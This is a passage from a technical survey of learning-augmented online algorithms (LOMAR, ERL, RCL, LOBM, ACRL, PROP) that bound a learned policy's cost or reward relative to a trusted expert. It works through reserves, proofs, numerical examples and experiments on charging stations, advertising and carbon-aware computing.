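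- If w is above both, LOMAR gains w − a and the expert gains w − b, so the reserve must change by at most b − a. Removing a and b changes every sum that included them by b − a. Inserting the same w into both lists can't then produce a sum larger than the larger of two neighbouring old sums plus b − a. The old reserve was also at least a − b, the first of the old sums, so the limit is never negative.
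- If w lies between a and b with a lower, LOMAR gains w − a and the expert gains nothing. LOMAR's partial sums rise by at most w − a, so the reserve does too.
- If w lies between them with b lower, the expert gains w − b and LOMAR gains nothing, so the reserve must fall by at least w − b. Up to w's place in the expert's new list, LOMAR's entries are all at least w and the expert's are at most w. Extending a sum to that place therefore never lowers it, and some largest sum includes w. That sum is w − b lower than it was with b in the list. The old reserve was at least a − b, which is enough to cover the fall.

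The table gives an example of each case, in the same order.

| w | LOMAR's list | Expert's list | LOMAR's gain | Expert's gain | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, 4), unchanged | (1, 6), unchanged | 0 | 0 | 3, unchanged |
| 10 | (4, 4) → (4, 10) | (1, 6) → (6, 10) | 6 | 9 | 3 → 0 |
| 3 | (1, 6) → (3, 6) | (4, 4), unchanged | 2 | 0 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | (4, 4), unchanged | (1, 6) → (3, 6) | 0 | 2 | 3 → 1 |

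In the third row, the reserve rises even though LOMAR copied the expert. This happens only with free disposal. LOMAR's gain of 2 covers the increase.

Let r be LOMAR's gain, r^π the expert's gain, and ΔG the change in the reserve. The lemma gives r ≥ r^π + ΔG. Since r is never negative and ρ is at most 1, r ≥ ρr ≥ ρ(r^π + ΔG). This is the condition the recipe requires of a fallback, which completes the proof.

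### Movement costs

Some programs control a quantity that is expensive to change, such as the output of a power plant or the number of servers running in a data centre. At each step t, the program receives the current cost function f_t, chooses an action x_t, and incurs two costs. The hitting cost f_t(x_t) depends on how well the action suits current conditions, and the movement cost d(x_t, x_{t−1}) is the distance from the previous action. The guarantee is now an upper limit on the program's total cost C, which must be at most (1 + λ)C^π + B, where C^π is the expert's total cost.

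In the earlier example with a cost for changing actions, the program couldn't afford to return to the expert because it had not set aside the cost of getting to the expert's position. ERL, the algorithm that Li and colleagues designed for memory costs, uses that distance as its reserve. It permits an action x at step t if

C_{t−1} + f_t(x) + d(x, x_{t−1}) + d(x, x^π_t) ≤ (1 + λ)C^π_t + B,

where x^π_t is the expert's action in its virtual run. The first three terms are the program's total cost after taking x, and the fourth is the reserve.

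The fallback is to move to wherever the expert is now. The proof that this is safe rests on the triangle inequality, which states that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the test held at step t. At step t + 1, the program moves straight from x_t to x^π_{t+1}. It could instead have gone through the expert's old position, so

d(x_t, x^π_{t+1}) ≤ d(x_t, x^π_t) + d(x^π_t, x^π_{t+1}).

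The old reserve covers the first part of the detour, and the second part is the expert's own movement cost. Both policies are now in the same place, so they incur the same hitting cost and the new reserve is zero. The left side of the inequality therefore rises by at most the expert's cost for the step, while the right side rises by (1 + λ) times that cost. The induction can begin because both policies start in the same position with zero cost.

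For example, let λ be 0.5 and B be 0. The program's total cost is 12, the expert's is 10, and they are 2 units apart. The test holds because 12 + 2 is below the limit of 15. The expert then moves 1 unit further away and incurs a hitting cost of 1, which raises its total to 12 and the limit to 18. If the program now joins the expert, it incurs a movement cost of 3 and a hitting cost of 1, which raises its total to 16.

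The reserve has no factor of 1 + λ here, whereas LOMAR multiplies its reserve by ρ. In matching, the reserve covers reward that the expert might still collect, which would raise the floor by only ρ times that amount. The reserve here covers movement costs that the program itself would incur in full.

A smaller reserve would not always be enough. Suppose the next cost function is zero at the expert's position and enormous everywhere else, and the expert stays where it is. The expert incurs no cost, so the limit doesn't rise, but the program incurs the cost of moving the whole distance to the expert.

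Li and colleagues pair ERL with a simple expert that ignores the movement cost and moves at every step to the point with the lowest hitting cost. If the hitting cost rises by at least α for each unit of distance from that point, this expert's total cost is at most max(2/α, 1) times the lowest total cost attainable in hindsight. With α = 1, λ = 0.5 and B = 0, ERL's total cost is therefore at most three times that lowest cost. When α is at least 2, the expert is optimal, because staying away from the point with the lowest hitting cost costs at least as much as moving there and back.

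### Squared costs and late information

The triangle inequality fails when the movement cost grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a move costs half its squared distance, the program is at 0, and the expert moves from 1 to 2. The expert's move costs 0.5, and a reserve for moving the program from 0 to 1 would add another 0.5. But moving the program directly from 0 to 2 costs 2, which is more than the two smaller moves together.

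The permitted factor of 1 + λ makes a different argument possible. For any two distances m and g,

½(m + g)² ≤ (1 + λ)·½m² + (1 + 1/λ)·½g².

Here m is the distance the expert moves and g is the gap between the program and the expert before that move. The first term on the right is the share of the expert's cost that the limit already allows, so the reserve only has to cover the second term. In the example with λ = 1, both terms equal 1 and add up to the program's cost of 2. The reserve must be much larger when λ is close to zero, because 1/λ grows without bound.

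RCL, short for robustness-constrained learning, applies this to a harder problem called smoothed online convex optimization with feedback delay. The movement cost can depend on the last n actions instead of just one. It is half the squared distance between the new action and a possibly nonlinear function of those n actions. For a drone, this function can account for gravity and air resistance at the previous speed. The constant L_i limits how much the function changes when the action from i steps earlier changes by one unit.

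Information can also arrive late. A drone that has to match a moving target's speed may receive that speed several steps after choosing its own. Until then, it can't compute the hitting cost of its own action or the expert's. RCL allows any delay up to a known maximum, and the missing information can arrive out of order or several items at a time.

RCL therefore has two reserves. Let g_t be the distance between the program's action and the expert's at step t. For each step whose hitting cost is still unknown, the program sets aside

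H_t = (β/2)(1 + 1/λ_0)·g_t²,

where β limits how sharply the hitting cost can curve, and λ_0 is a constant between 0 and λ. For future movement costs, it sets aside

G_t = ½(1 + 1/λ_0)(1 + L_1 + … + L_n) × [(L_1 + … + L_n)·g_t² + (L_2 + … + L_n)·g_{t−1}² + … + L_n·g_{t−n+1}²].

An older gap has a smaller weight because it can affect fewer future movement costs, and after n steps its weight is zero. The test adds both reserves to the program's known hitting costs and its movement costs, and requires the sum to be at most (1 + λ) times the expert's corresponding known costs.

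The reserve for unknown hitting costs works because a non-negative cost that can't curve sharply can't be steep where it is low. If the expert's action turns out to have a low cost, the cost of a nearby action can't be very high. The program's hitting cost is at most (1 + λ_0) times the expert's, plus H_t. For example, suppose the cost is the squared distance to a target, so β = 2, and λ_0 = 1. If the program chose 3 and the expert chose 2, H_t is 2. If the target turns out to be 1, the program's cost is 4 and the expert's is 1, so the program's cost exactly equals the bound, 2 × 1 + 2. No other target puts the program's cost above the bound. Replacing the reserve with the actual costs therefore can't break the limit.

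Returning to the expert is safe for a similar reason. If the program copies the expert at step t, the current gap is zero, but earlier gaps still affect the movement cost. By the inequality for squares, they add at most

½(1 + 1/λ)(L_1·g_{t−1} + … + L_n·g_{t−n})²

beyond what the limit allows. Meanwhile, each old gap has become one step older, so the weight of g_{t−i}² in the brackets falls by exactly L_i. The reserve falls by

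½(1 + 1/λ_0)(1 + L_1 + … + L_n)(L_1·g_{t−1}² + … + L_n·g_{t−n}²),

which is at least as large, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The expert's action is therefore always permitted, and RCL takes the permitted action closest to the learned policy's proposal.

This guarantees that RCL's cost is at most (1 + λ) times the expert's on every instance, for any λ above zero. Li and colleagues use iROBD as the expert. It has the best known competitive ratio for this problem, and RCL's competitive ratio is at most (1 + λ) times iROBD's.

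They also show when the learned policy has complete freedom. Without delays and with the best choice of λ_0, which is √(1 + λ) − 1, RCL accepts a learned action unchanged if its squared distance from the expert's action is at most

2(√(1 + λ) − 1)² / (β + (1 + L_1 + … + L_n)²)

times what the expert pays in that step. With λ = 3, β = 2, n = 1 and L_1 = 1, this fraction is one third, so in a step that costs the expert 3, the learned action can be up to 1 unit away. This range doesn't depend on what the program did earlier. A learned policy that always stays within it keeps its own cost exactly, and the limit of 1 + λ still holds. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can combine a finite worst-case limit with full use of a perfect policy in general, so a condition of this kind is necessary.

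Li and colleagues tested RCL on managing batteries at electric-vehicle charging stations. With information arriving one hour late and λ = 1, RCL's average cost was 1.36 times the optimum and its worst was 2.48 times. The figures were 2.31 and 4.76 for iROBD alone, and 1.28 and 8.42 for a neural network alone. RCL's average was slightly worse than the network's, but it avoided the network's worst failures. The theorem allows RCL's cost to be up to twice iROBD's, which would be about 9.5 times the optimum on iROBD's worst instance. The result of 2.48 is therefore evidence about these data and does not follow from the guarantee alone.

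The 2025 work on water tanks uses the same kind of reserve. *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) presents two algorithms for the case where gradient information arrives late. They minimize dynamic regret, which is the extra cost relative to a sequence of decisions that can change over time. RCL instead guarantees that its cost on every instance is at most a chosen multiple of a particular expert's.

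### Budgets with bids of any size

In matching, every assignment uses one unit of capacity. In advertising, each item is often an advertiser with a budget b(u), and assigning arrival v to it earns the bid w(u,v) and takes the same amount from the budget. An assignment is impossible if the bid exceeds the remaining budget. *Online Budgeted Matching with General Bids* (Yang, Wierman and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem without the common assumptions that bids are tiny compared with budgets and that an advertiser can pay part of its last bid. Neither assumption holds when, for example, a cloud provider places virtual machines on servers, because a machine can take up much of a server and the provider can't split it.

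The difficulty depends on κ, the largest ratio of any bid to the advertiser's budget. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − κ of OPT. For example, let κ = 0.5 and suppose one advertiser has a budget of 100 and the first bid is 0.01. The algorithm has to accept it, because it would earn nothing if no more bids came. The next bid is 50, and the algorithm has to accept that too, because otherwise it would have earned only 0.01 if the instance ended there. When another bid of 50 arrives, the algorithm can't accept it in full because it has only 49.99 left. It has earned 50.01, while OPT skips the first bid and earns 100.

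Yang and colleagues first give MetaAd, an algorithm without learning. It multiplies each bid by a factor that falls as the advertiser's budget runs out, then picks the advertiser with the highest scaled bid. With the right factor, it guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of OPT for tiny bids, the best possible for a deterministic algorithm. Among the exponential factors they study, the best one makes MetaAd spend more conservatively as κ rises to about 0.26. Above that, the best choice is a constant factor, which turns MetaAd into Greedy, with a ratio of (1 − κ)/(2 − κ), or one third at κ = 0.5.

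LOBM, the learning-augmented version, lets a neural network choose the discounts. It maintains an upper bound on OPT, built from its own scores and spending, and restricts the discounts so that its reward always stays above a fixed fraction of that bound. It does this without an expert or a virtual run.

The bound uses a price p(u) for each unit of an advertiser's budget and a credit q(v) for each arrival, none of them negative. Suppose that for every pair of advertiser and arrival,

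w(u,v)·p(u) + q(v) ≥ w(u,v).

Summing this inequality over OPT's assignments gives OPT's total on the right. The left side is at most D, the sum of all b(u)·p(u) and all q(v), because OPT spends at most b(u) of each budget and uses each arrival at most once. OPT's total is therefore at most D, so an algorithm that earns at least η times D also earns at least η times OPT's total, even without access to OPT's decisions.

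For each arrival, the network proposes a discount z for every advertiser. LOBM adjusts the discounts that fall outside the permitted range, gives each advertiser that can afford its bid w a score of w(1 − z), and picks the highest. It then updates the bound:

- The arrival's credit becomes w(1 − z)/a.
- The chosen advertiser's price rises by wz/(a·b(u)), plus a correction for the size of the bid.

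Here a = s(1 − e^(−θ)). The designer chooses θ, which shapes the prices, and a strictness s between 0 and 1. (Yang and colleagues call the strictness λ, but a higher λ strengthens their guarantee and weakens the one in RCL.) Apart from the correction, each assignment adds w/a to D regardless of the discount. The discount only determines how this amount is split between the advertiser's price and the arrival's credit.

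Two conditions define the permitted range of z. The first is (1 − z)/a ≥ 1 − p(u). Because LOBM picks the highest score, this ensures that the arrival's credit is large enough for every advertiser that could have afforded the bid. The second requires that after the assignment, the advertiser's price is at least

(e^(θy) − 1)/(e^θ − 1),

where y is the share of its budget it has then spent. This minimum rises from 0 for an untouched budget to 1 for an empty one.

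The second condition is the invariant. When an advertiser can't afford a bid, the credit for that arrival may be too small, so LOBM raises the prices of all such advertisers to 1 at the end. Each has spent at least 1 − κ of its budget, so its price was already fairly close to 1 if κ is small, and the increase adds only a limited multiple of LOBM's reward to D.

LOBM also needs a proof that the permitted range is never empty. As long as the invariant holds, the discount s·e^(−θ(1 − y)) meets both conditions, where y is the share spent before the assignment. This discount serves the same purpose as copying the expert does in LOMAR. If the network's proposal is outside the range, LOBM uses the nearest permitted discount.

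Suppose an advertiser has an untouched budget of 100 and bids 10, with s = 0.5 and θ = 1. The network can choose any discount from 0.18 to 0.68, so the score can range from 3.2 to 8.2. At s = 1, both limits equal 0.37. The update then leaves the price at its minimum, so the range for the next bid is also a single value, and the network never has any influence. The strongest guarantee therefore comes from a fixed rule, and using learning requires a lower s.

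Yang and colleagues prove that LOBM's competitive ratio against OPT is at least

s(1 − e^(−θ)) / (1 + s·[(1 − e^(−θκ))/(1 − κ) + ((1 − e^(−θ))/θ)·max(0, (e^(θκ) − 1)/κ − 1)]).

With θ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Largest bid as a share of the budget (κ) | Guarantee at s = 1 | Guarantee at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

In a test on movie advertising, LOBM with s = 0.8 earned 0.937 of OPT on average and 0.854 in the worst instance. The network alone earned 0.936 and 0.790, MetaAd 0.934 and 0.852, and Greedy 0.933 and 0.794. Learning added very little to the average. LOBM's worst result was clearly better than the network's, but MetaAd's was almost as good without any training. The theorem guarantees only about half of OPT at s = 0.8 even for tiny bids, so it does not explain LOBM's worst result of 0.854.

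A guarantee against OPT doesn't ensure that the new system earns a set share of what the old one would have earned. Someone who needs that promise can use the recipe to add a virtual run to the budget problem. The following reserve is not part of LOBM or LOMAR, but its proof is short. For each advertiser, compare how much of the budget the program and the expert have spent:

- If the program has spent no more than the expert, the reserve is zero.
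- If it has spent more, the reserve is the extra spending plus the advertiser's largest possible bid, or the expert's remaining budget with that advertiser if this is smaller.

When the program copies the expert, its extra spending stays the same, so the reserve can't rise. The program can fail to copy a bid of w only if it has less budget left than the expert, which means it has spent more. It then skips the arrival, and its extra spending falls by w. If some extra spending remains, the reserve also falls by w. If none remains, the reserve falls to zero. It was at least w before, because w can't exceed the largest bid or the expert's remaining budget. The invariant holds in each case.

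The reserve has to include a whole bid because a small difference in spending can block a large assignment. Suppose the budget is 100, the largest bid is 50, and the program has spent 1 while the expert has spent nothing. The reserve is then 51. If two bids of 50 follow and the expert takes both, the program can take only the first, so the expert gains 50 on the program. With B = 0, the program would need to have built up a considerable surplus from other assignments before it could accept the bid of 1.

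With Greedy as the expert, κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, this version guarantees 0.27 of OPT, between LOBM's values at s = 0.5 and s = 1. The guarantee is much higher on instances where Greedy does well. Greedy's worst result in the movie test was 0.794 of OPT, so the same rule would have guaranteed about 0.64 of OPT on every instance in that test. LOBM is the better choice when there is no trusted expert to compare with, or when the program can't simulate one.

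## When the expert's state cannot be simulated

A virtual run is possible only if the program can work out what would have happened to the expert. Suppose a learned policy controls the cooling in a data centre where a rule-based controller has kept temperatures safe for years. In the first hour, the learned policy uses less cooling than the rule-based controller would have, and the room reaches 26 degrees. The rule-based controller would have kept the room cooler, but nobody can say exactly how much cooler without an exact model of the servers, the weather and the machinery, which nobody has. An hour later, that controller would have faced a different temperature, taken a different action and incurred a different cost. The program observes none of this, so it can't compute the expert's total or a reserve that depends on the expert's state.

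Giving the expert's rules the current temperature of 26 degrees still shows what the expert would do in the real state. Two algorithms from 2023, ACRL and PROP, use this. Both keep the program's action within some distance of the expert's action, but they set that distance differently.

### What ACRL promises and assumes

Yang and colleagues designed ACRL, short for anytime-competitive reinforcement learning, for episodes of H rounds. In round h, the program observes the state s_h and chooses an action a_h. It then incurs a cost, and a random function that the program never sees determines the next state. The promise is

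C_h ≤ (1 + λ)C^π_h + hb

after every round h of every episode. C_h is the program's total cost so far, C^π_h is what the expert's would have been, and λ and b are non-negative. Reward is a separate quantity here. In the cooling example, the cost could measure overheating and the reward could measure energy savings, which ACRL maximizes on average within the limit on cost.

Both totals refer to the same random draws, as in LOMAR's guarantee, so a hot day raises both. The promise holds with certainty, whereas CUCRL2 meets its condition only with high probability. This certainty depends on three assumptions:

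- **Limited sensitivity.** Changing the state or the action by one unit changes the cost by at most L_c and the next state by at most L_f. The expert's own action changes by at most L_π when the state changes by one unit. Such limits are called Lipschitz constants, and the program must know them.
- **A known minimum cost.** Every round costs at least ε, which may be zero.
- **An expert that keeps nearby states near.** If the expert took over from two states one unit apart, the resulting states would be at most p(k) apart after k rounds. The function p is known, and p(0) = 1.

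A thermostat is one such expert. If it takes over two identical rooms, one at 24 degrees and the other at 26, their temperatures soon converge.

### From an unobservable gap to a budget

Let d_h be the distance between the program's action and the one the expert would take in the real state s_h. The program can compute d_h in every round, and Yang and colleagues use d_h to bound the cost gap, which the program can't observe.

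The proof compares a series of imaginary runs in which the expert takes over from round 1, from round 2, and so on. Two neighbouring runs are identical until their actions differ in some round j, so their next states are at most L_f·d_j apart. The expert controls both runs from then on, so k rounds later the states are at most p(k)·L_f·d_j apart. The sum of these bounds limits how far the real state can be from the one the expert would have reached.

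A gap between the states changes the cost directly, and also indirectly because the expert acts differently in the two states. Together, these effects come to at most L_c(1 + L_π) per unit of distance. The deviation also adds up to L_c·d_j to the cost of its own round. Over the rest of the episode, a deviation in round j can therefore add at most Γ_j·d_j, where the sensitivity Γ_j is

Γ_j = L_c + L_c(1 + L_π)L_f · [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(H − 1 − j)].

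In the last round the bracket is empty, and Γ_H is just L_c.

The expert's total is unknown, but after h rounds it is at least hε. The promise therefore allows at least h(λε + b) of extra cost, and it holds if

Γ_1d_1 + … + Γ_hd_h ≤ h(λε + b)

after every round. This inequality contains nothing that the program can't compute.

ACRL enforces it through anytime-competitive decision-making (ACD). ACD starts with a budget D_1 = λε + b and requires Γ_h·d_h ≤ D_h in each round, where d_h is the distance between the action taken and the expert's action. It accepts the learned policy's proposal if that distance would be at most D_h/Γ_h, and otherwise takes the permitted action nearest to the proposal. If the expert would use 10 units of cooling, the learned policy proposes 8, and the permitted distance is 0.2, ACD uses 9.8.

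For the next round, ACD calculates two budgets and uses the larger:

- The *carried-over budget* is whatever remains of the old one, plus λε + b.
- The *recalculated budget* uses the costs observed so far. For each past round i, ACD subtracts from the real cost c_i the most that deviations could have added to it. The result, or ε if that is higher, is a lower bound ĉ_i on the expert's cost. The budget is then λε + b plus the sum of (1 + λ)ĉ_i − c_i over all past rounds, minus the most that past deviations can still add to future costs.

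The carried-over budget is never below λε + b, because ACD never uses more than the available budget. ACD therefore always permits the expert's action in the real state. If λε + b is above zero, the learned policy can also depart somewhat from the expert in every round, whatever it did earlier. LOMAR does not guarantee this, since its test can reject every departure from the expert for a long time.

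### Two rounds by hand

Suppose λ = 0.2, ε = 1 and b = 0.1, so the first budget is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The episode has two rounds, with L_c = 0.5 and L_f = L_π = 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1.5 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2. In round 1, the program's action can be up to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 away from the expert's.

Suppose the program follows the expert in round 1 and the cost is 4. The carried-over budget is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. But since the program did what the expert would have done, the expert's cost would also have been 4, and the recalculated budget is 0.3 + 1.2 × 4 − 4 = 1.1. ACD uses 1.1, which allows a deviation of 2.2 in round 2.

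| Round 1 | Cost in round 1 | Carried-over budget | Recalculated budget | Budget for round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert | 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Follows the expert | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Deviates by 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deviates by 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the expert's cost might have been 4, in which case the learned action saved 0.1. This saving adds nothing to the budget, which is even slightly lower than in the row above. ACD can't distinguish a good action from an easy round, so it has to allow for an expert's cost of only 3.8. LOMAR has access to the expert's total, so any reward the learned policy gains over the expert adds to the budget in full.

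The recalculated budget is also lower than necessary. The promise after round 2 includes 2b, but the published formula adds b only once, for the coming round. Adding b for past rounds too would raise the first row's budget to 1.2, and the proof would still hold. This correction could matter over a long episode with a sizeable b.

The function p has a much larger effect. In an episode of 24 rounds with the same constants, if the expert halves any gap between two states in each round, the sensitivity in round 1 is about 2.5 and the permitted deviation is 0.12. If the expert only keeps the gap from growing, the sensitivity is 23.5 and the permitted deviation falls to 0.013. ACRL therefore suits experts that correct disturbances quickly. With other experts, the guarantee still holds, but the learned policy has almost no influence at the start.

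### If the constants are wrong

Overestimating the Lipschitz constants or p, or underestimating ε, makes the budget smaller than necessary. This doesn't break the guarantee, but the opposite errors can. Suppose L_c is really 2 in the two-round example, but the designer set it to 0.5. The expert's cost in round 1 would have been 1, so the limit is 1.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.3. ACD permits a deviation of 0.2, which can raise the cost by 0.4 to 1.4, above the limit.

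The program's records would not show this. Using the wrong constant, ACD calculates from the observed cost of 1.4 that the expert's cost was at least 1.3, which would put the limit at 1.66 or more. In LOMAR, a maximum reward that is set too low eventually shows up in the log, but in ACD the wrong constant also distorts the estimate of the expert's cost that a check would use.

Finding valid constants can be difficult. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can estimate them from prior knowledge of systems such as cooling equipment and power grids. But in their main experiment, the cost is x² + x + 1, where x is the amount of unfinished work. An extra unit of work adds 4 to the cost when x is 1, and 42 when x is 20. Because this increase keeps growing with x, no constant is valid unless there is a limit on how much work can pile up.

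Later research has not removed the assumption. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes a known Lipschitz constant and describes this as very common in safe learning. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) mentions that the constant can be approximated from data. But the steepest change in a dataset is only a lower bound on the true constant, so a designer has to add a safety margin and can't prove from the data alone that it is large enough.

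### What b allows

Unlike LOMAR's slack B, the term hb grows with time. With b = 0.1, the program's cost after 1,000 rounds can exceed (1 + λ) times the expert's by up to 100. If the expert's cost is at least ε in every round, hb is at most b/ε times the expert's total cost. The guarantee then limits the program's total cost to 1 + λ + b/ε times the expert's, or 1.3 times in the example.

When ε is zero, there is no such limit. The expert might incur no cost for 1,000 rounds, and the program could still incur a cost of 100. Setting b to zero too would rule this out, but the first budget would then be zero, and the program would have to copy the expert until the expert's costs raised the budget above zero. With λ = 0.2, a first round that costs 4 would give a budget of 0.8 for the next.

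### Two sources of lost reward

The constraint reduces the reward that even a perfectly trained policy can earn. Let η be the largest distance between the expert's action and that of the best unconstrained policy in any state. Yang and colleagues prove that the best policy under ACD loses at most

L_Q,h · max(0, η − (λε + b + g_h)/Γ_h)

in round h, on average over episodes. Here g_h is the extra budget from recalculation, or zero if there is none, and L_Q,h limits how much the best policy's expected future reward can change per unit of action. If η is 1 and the permitted deviation is 0.2, as in round 1 of the example, the program can fall 0.8 short of the best action. With L_Q,h = 2, this could cost it 1.6 in reward. The loss disappears if the permitted deviation is always at least η.

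The constraint applies in every episode, so more training can't remove this loss, and the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, although Yang and colleagues call the loss inevitable. ACD's test is stricter than the promise requires, which may cause some of the loss, so a better test could reduce it.

The other loss comes from learning. The environment's behavior is initially unknown, so ACRL keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and plans each episode with the most optimistic one. With high probability, its total shortfall over K episodes, relative to the best policy under ACD, grows roughly with √K for a simple class of models. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes therefore makes the total shortfall about ten times as large and the average shortfall per episode about a tenth as large.

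A tighter constraint increases the permanent loss but can speed up learning, because it leaves fewer situations and actions to learn about. In the experiments, ACRL converged faster with λ = 2 and b = 2 than with looser settings.

### The carbon-aware computing test

Yang and colleagues tested ACRL on a simulated data centre that can postpone some of its work, such as training models, until more renewable energy is available. In each round, the program decides how much energy to use for computing. The reward combines revenue with penalties for exceeding the renewable supply and for changing energy use abruptly. The cost, a measure of service quality, depends on unfinished work. The expert ignores carbon and revenue and finishes as much work as it can. The data came from records of renewable generation in California and demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with three months for training and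 two later months for testing.

The expert's cost per episode averaged 27.92 and was 34.95 at worst. A policy trained only for reward, which did not include this cost, averaged 2,070.14 and reached 5,015.62.

A more relevant comparison is constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the average cost during training. With b = 2, it met its average limit in the tests, but in 27.5% of cases at λ = 2 and 58.6% at λ = 6 it violated the limit that applies to every round. Surprisingly, the rate was higher at the looser setting, possibly because the average limit was looser too and let the policy concentrate more of its cost in bad episodes.

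ACD had no violations, even when it was correcting an untrained network that made random proposals. The theorem predicts this if the constants are valid. Since the experimenters built the simulator, the result doesn't show how hard it would be to find valid constants for a real data centre. The random proposals also earned very little reward.

At every setting tested, ACRL earned more reward than a policy trained without ACD and then run under it. In a second experiment, which ran AI models on battery power, the cost was zero whenever the battery had enough energy, so ε was zero and the whole initial budget came from b, which was 6. Constrained reinforcement learning earned more reward than ACRL in this experiment because ACRL has to satisfy its limit in every episode.

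### PROP and advice from Q-values

ACRL does not account for how good the learned policy seems to be. Many learned policies provide evidence about this, because they choose actions by estimating each action's *Q-value*. When the aim is to minimize cost, the Q-value of an action is the total expected cost from now to the end if the program takes that action and then acts optimally. The learned policy picks the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimates keep turning out too low, that is a reason to trust the policy less.

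*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in PROP, the projection pursuit policy. PROP handles a single long run of T steps in which the costs and dynamics can change. At each step, it takes the action closest to the learned policy's proposal that is within a radius R_t of the expert's action in the real state.

If the program receives only the proposed action, PROP sets R_t to a fixed fraction λ of the distance between the two actions. With λ = 0.25 and actions 4 units apart, it moves 1 unit from the expert's action towards the learned one. A higher λ preserves more of a good policy's advantage but also incurs more of a bad policy's losses. Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for this fixed-fraction rule. Even if the learned policy is perfect, the program never moves all the way to the policy's action.

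With access to the Q-values, PROP adjusts the radius as it goes. After each step, it computes an error,

δ_t = (cost of the last step) + (lowest Q-value now) − (Q-value of the last action when the program took it).

If the Q-value was 10, the step cost 3 and the lowest Q-value is now 9, the error is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2. The radius is

R_t = max(0, η_t − (β/L_Q)(δ_1 + … + δ_t)),

where η_t is now the distance between the two proposed actions at step t, L_Q limits how sharply the estimated Q-values change with the action, and β determines how strongly PROP reacts to errors. If the actions are 4 apart, β/L_Q is 0.5 and the errors add up to 2, the radius is 3. PROP then goes three quarters of the way to the learned action.

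As long as PROP has followed the learned policy exactly, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the sum equals the cost so far plus the current estimate of the remaining cost, minus the original estimate. If the original estimate was 100, the cost so far is 40, and the remaining cost is now estimated at 75, the sum is 40 + 75 − 100 = 15.

### What PROP guarantees

PROP's guarantee bounds the ratio of its expected cost to the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve. Suppose the expert's ratio is at most ρ_0. Li and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, PROP's ratio is 1 if the Q-values are perfect and otherwise at most ρ_0 plus a term that vanishes as T grows. This is a much better trade-off than the fixed fraction can offer. But the guarantee concerns averages over long runs, and does not bound PROP's cost by a multiple of the expert's on any particular run.

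The proof relies on assumptions similar to ACRL's. Costs must not change too sharply with the state or action, and the effects of a disturbance must fade under the expert. Specifically, if the expert starts from two different distributions of states and actions, the distance between the distributions after k steps must be at most s(k) times the initial distance, and the sum s(0) + s(1) + … must be at most a constant C_s. Some standard control methods satisfy this condition. So does any policy that, on a finite set of states, moves from each state to every other in one step with at least some fixed positive probability.

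PROP can run without a value for C_s, whereas ACRL needs its constants to calculate the budget. In the simplest case, the proof shows that PROP's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most L_C·C_s times the sum of its expected radii, where L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. With L_C = 0.5, C_s = 3 and a radius of 0.2, the bound is 0.3 per step. This matches the first round of the ACRL example, where a sensitivity of 1.5 and a deviation of 0.2 used up a budget of 0.3. A designer who knew the constants could therefore cap PROP's radii to limit how much its average cost exceeds the expert's.

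The proof for bad Q-values also assumes that no Q-value estimate is wrong by more than a constant Δ, and the extra term vanishes only if Δ grows more slowly than T. Under this condition, the learned policy can't lose much more than Δ in total before the errors add up to a positive number. A large enough β then reduces the radius to zero.

If Δ can grow with T, the protection can fail completely. Suppose there is only one state, where the expert's action costs 1 per step and the learned policy's action costs 10. The estimated Q-value of the learned action is 10 times the number of remaining steps, and the estimate for the expert's action is slightly higher. Each step costs exactly what the estimates predicted, so every error is zero and PROP follows the learned policy to the end, at ten times the expert's cost. The mistake is in the estimate for the expert's action, which PROP never tries.

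Trying the expert's action wouldn't necessarily help. If its cost were lower than its Q-value had predicted, the error would be negative and the radius would grow, giving more influence to the policy whose estimate had just proved wrong.

Chance affects the sum too. Even with perfect Q-values, an unlucky run produces positive errors and pulls PROP towards the expert. A lucky run can't make up for this, because PROP never goes beyond the learned action. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses the average error, which is zero, as if lucky and unlucky runs cancelled out. The claim that PROP fully preserves a perfect policy's performance is therefore safe only when the dynamics are deterministic. Slightly wrong Q-values are a further issue. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that even an optimal pair of guarantees, one for perfect predictions and one for arbitrarily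 bad ones, need not control performance when the error is small.

Li and colleagues tested PROP on a simulated robot that had to follow a path it didn't know in advance. The learned policy was unstable on its own and never converged. The average reward was highest with β between 5 and 25, so a mixture did better than either the learned policy or the expert alone. In another test, the average disturbance changed direction after 700 of 1,000 episodes, and PROP recovered quickly with β = 10. When they restricted the robot to smaller actions, β = 1 worked well, which suggests that β needs tuning for each system.

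*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) presents a method that learns its trust setting while it runs, instead of using one chosen in advance. The method combines machine-learned and standard predictions to control constrained nonlinear systems. Its competitive-ratio bound still requires regularity assumptions about the system.

### Weaker assumptions, different promises

Some later methods avoid the unobservable comparison by guaranteeing something else. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which keeps the expected cost of each episode below a fixed limit d. This doesn't require knowing what the expert's cost would have been, only an upper estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the expert for the rest of the episode. If that estimate plus the cost so far is below d, the program takes the action. Otherwise it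 uses the expert's action.

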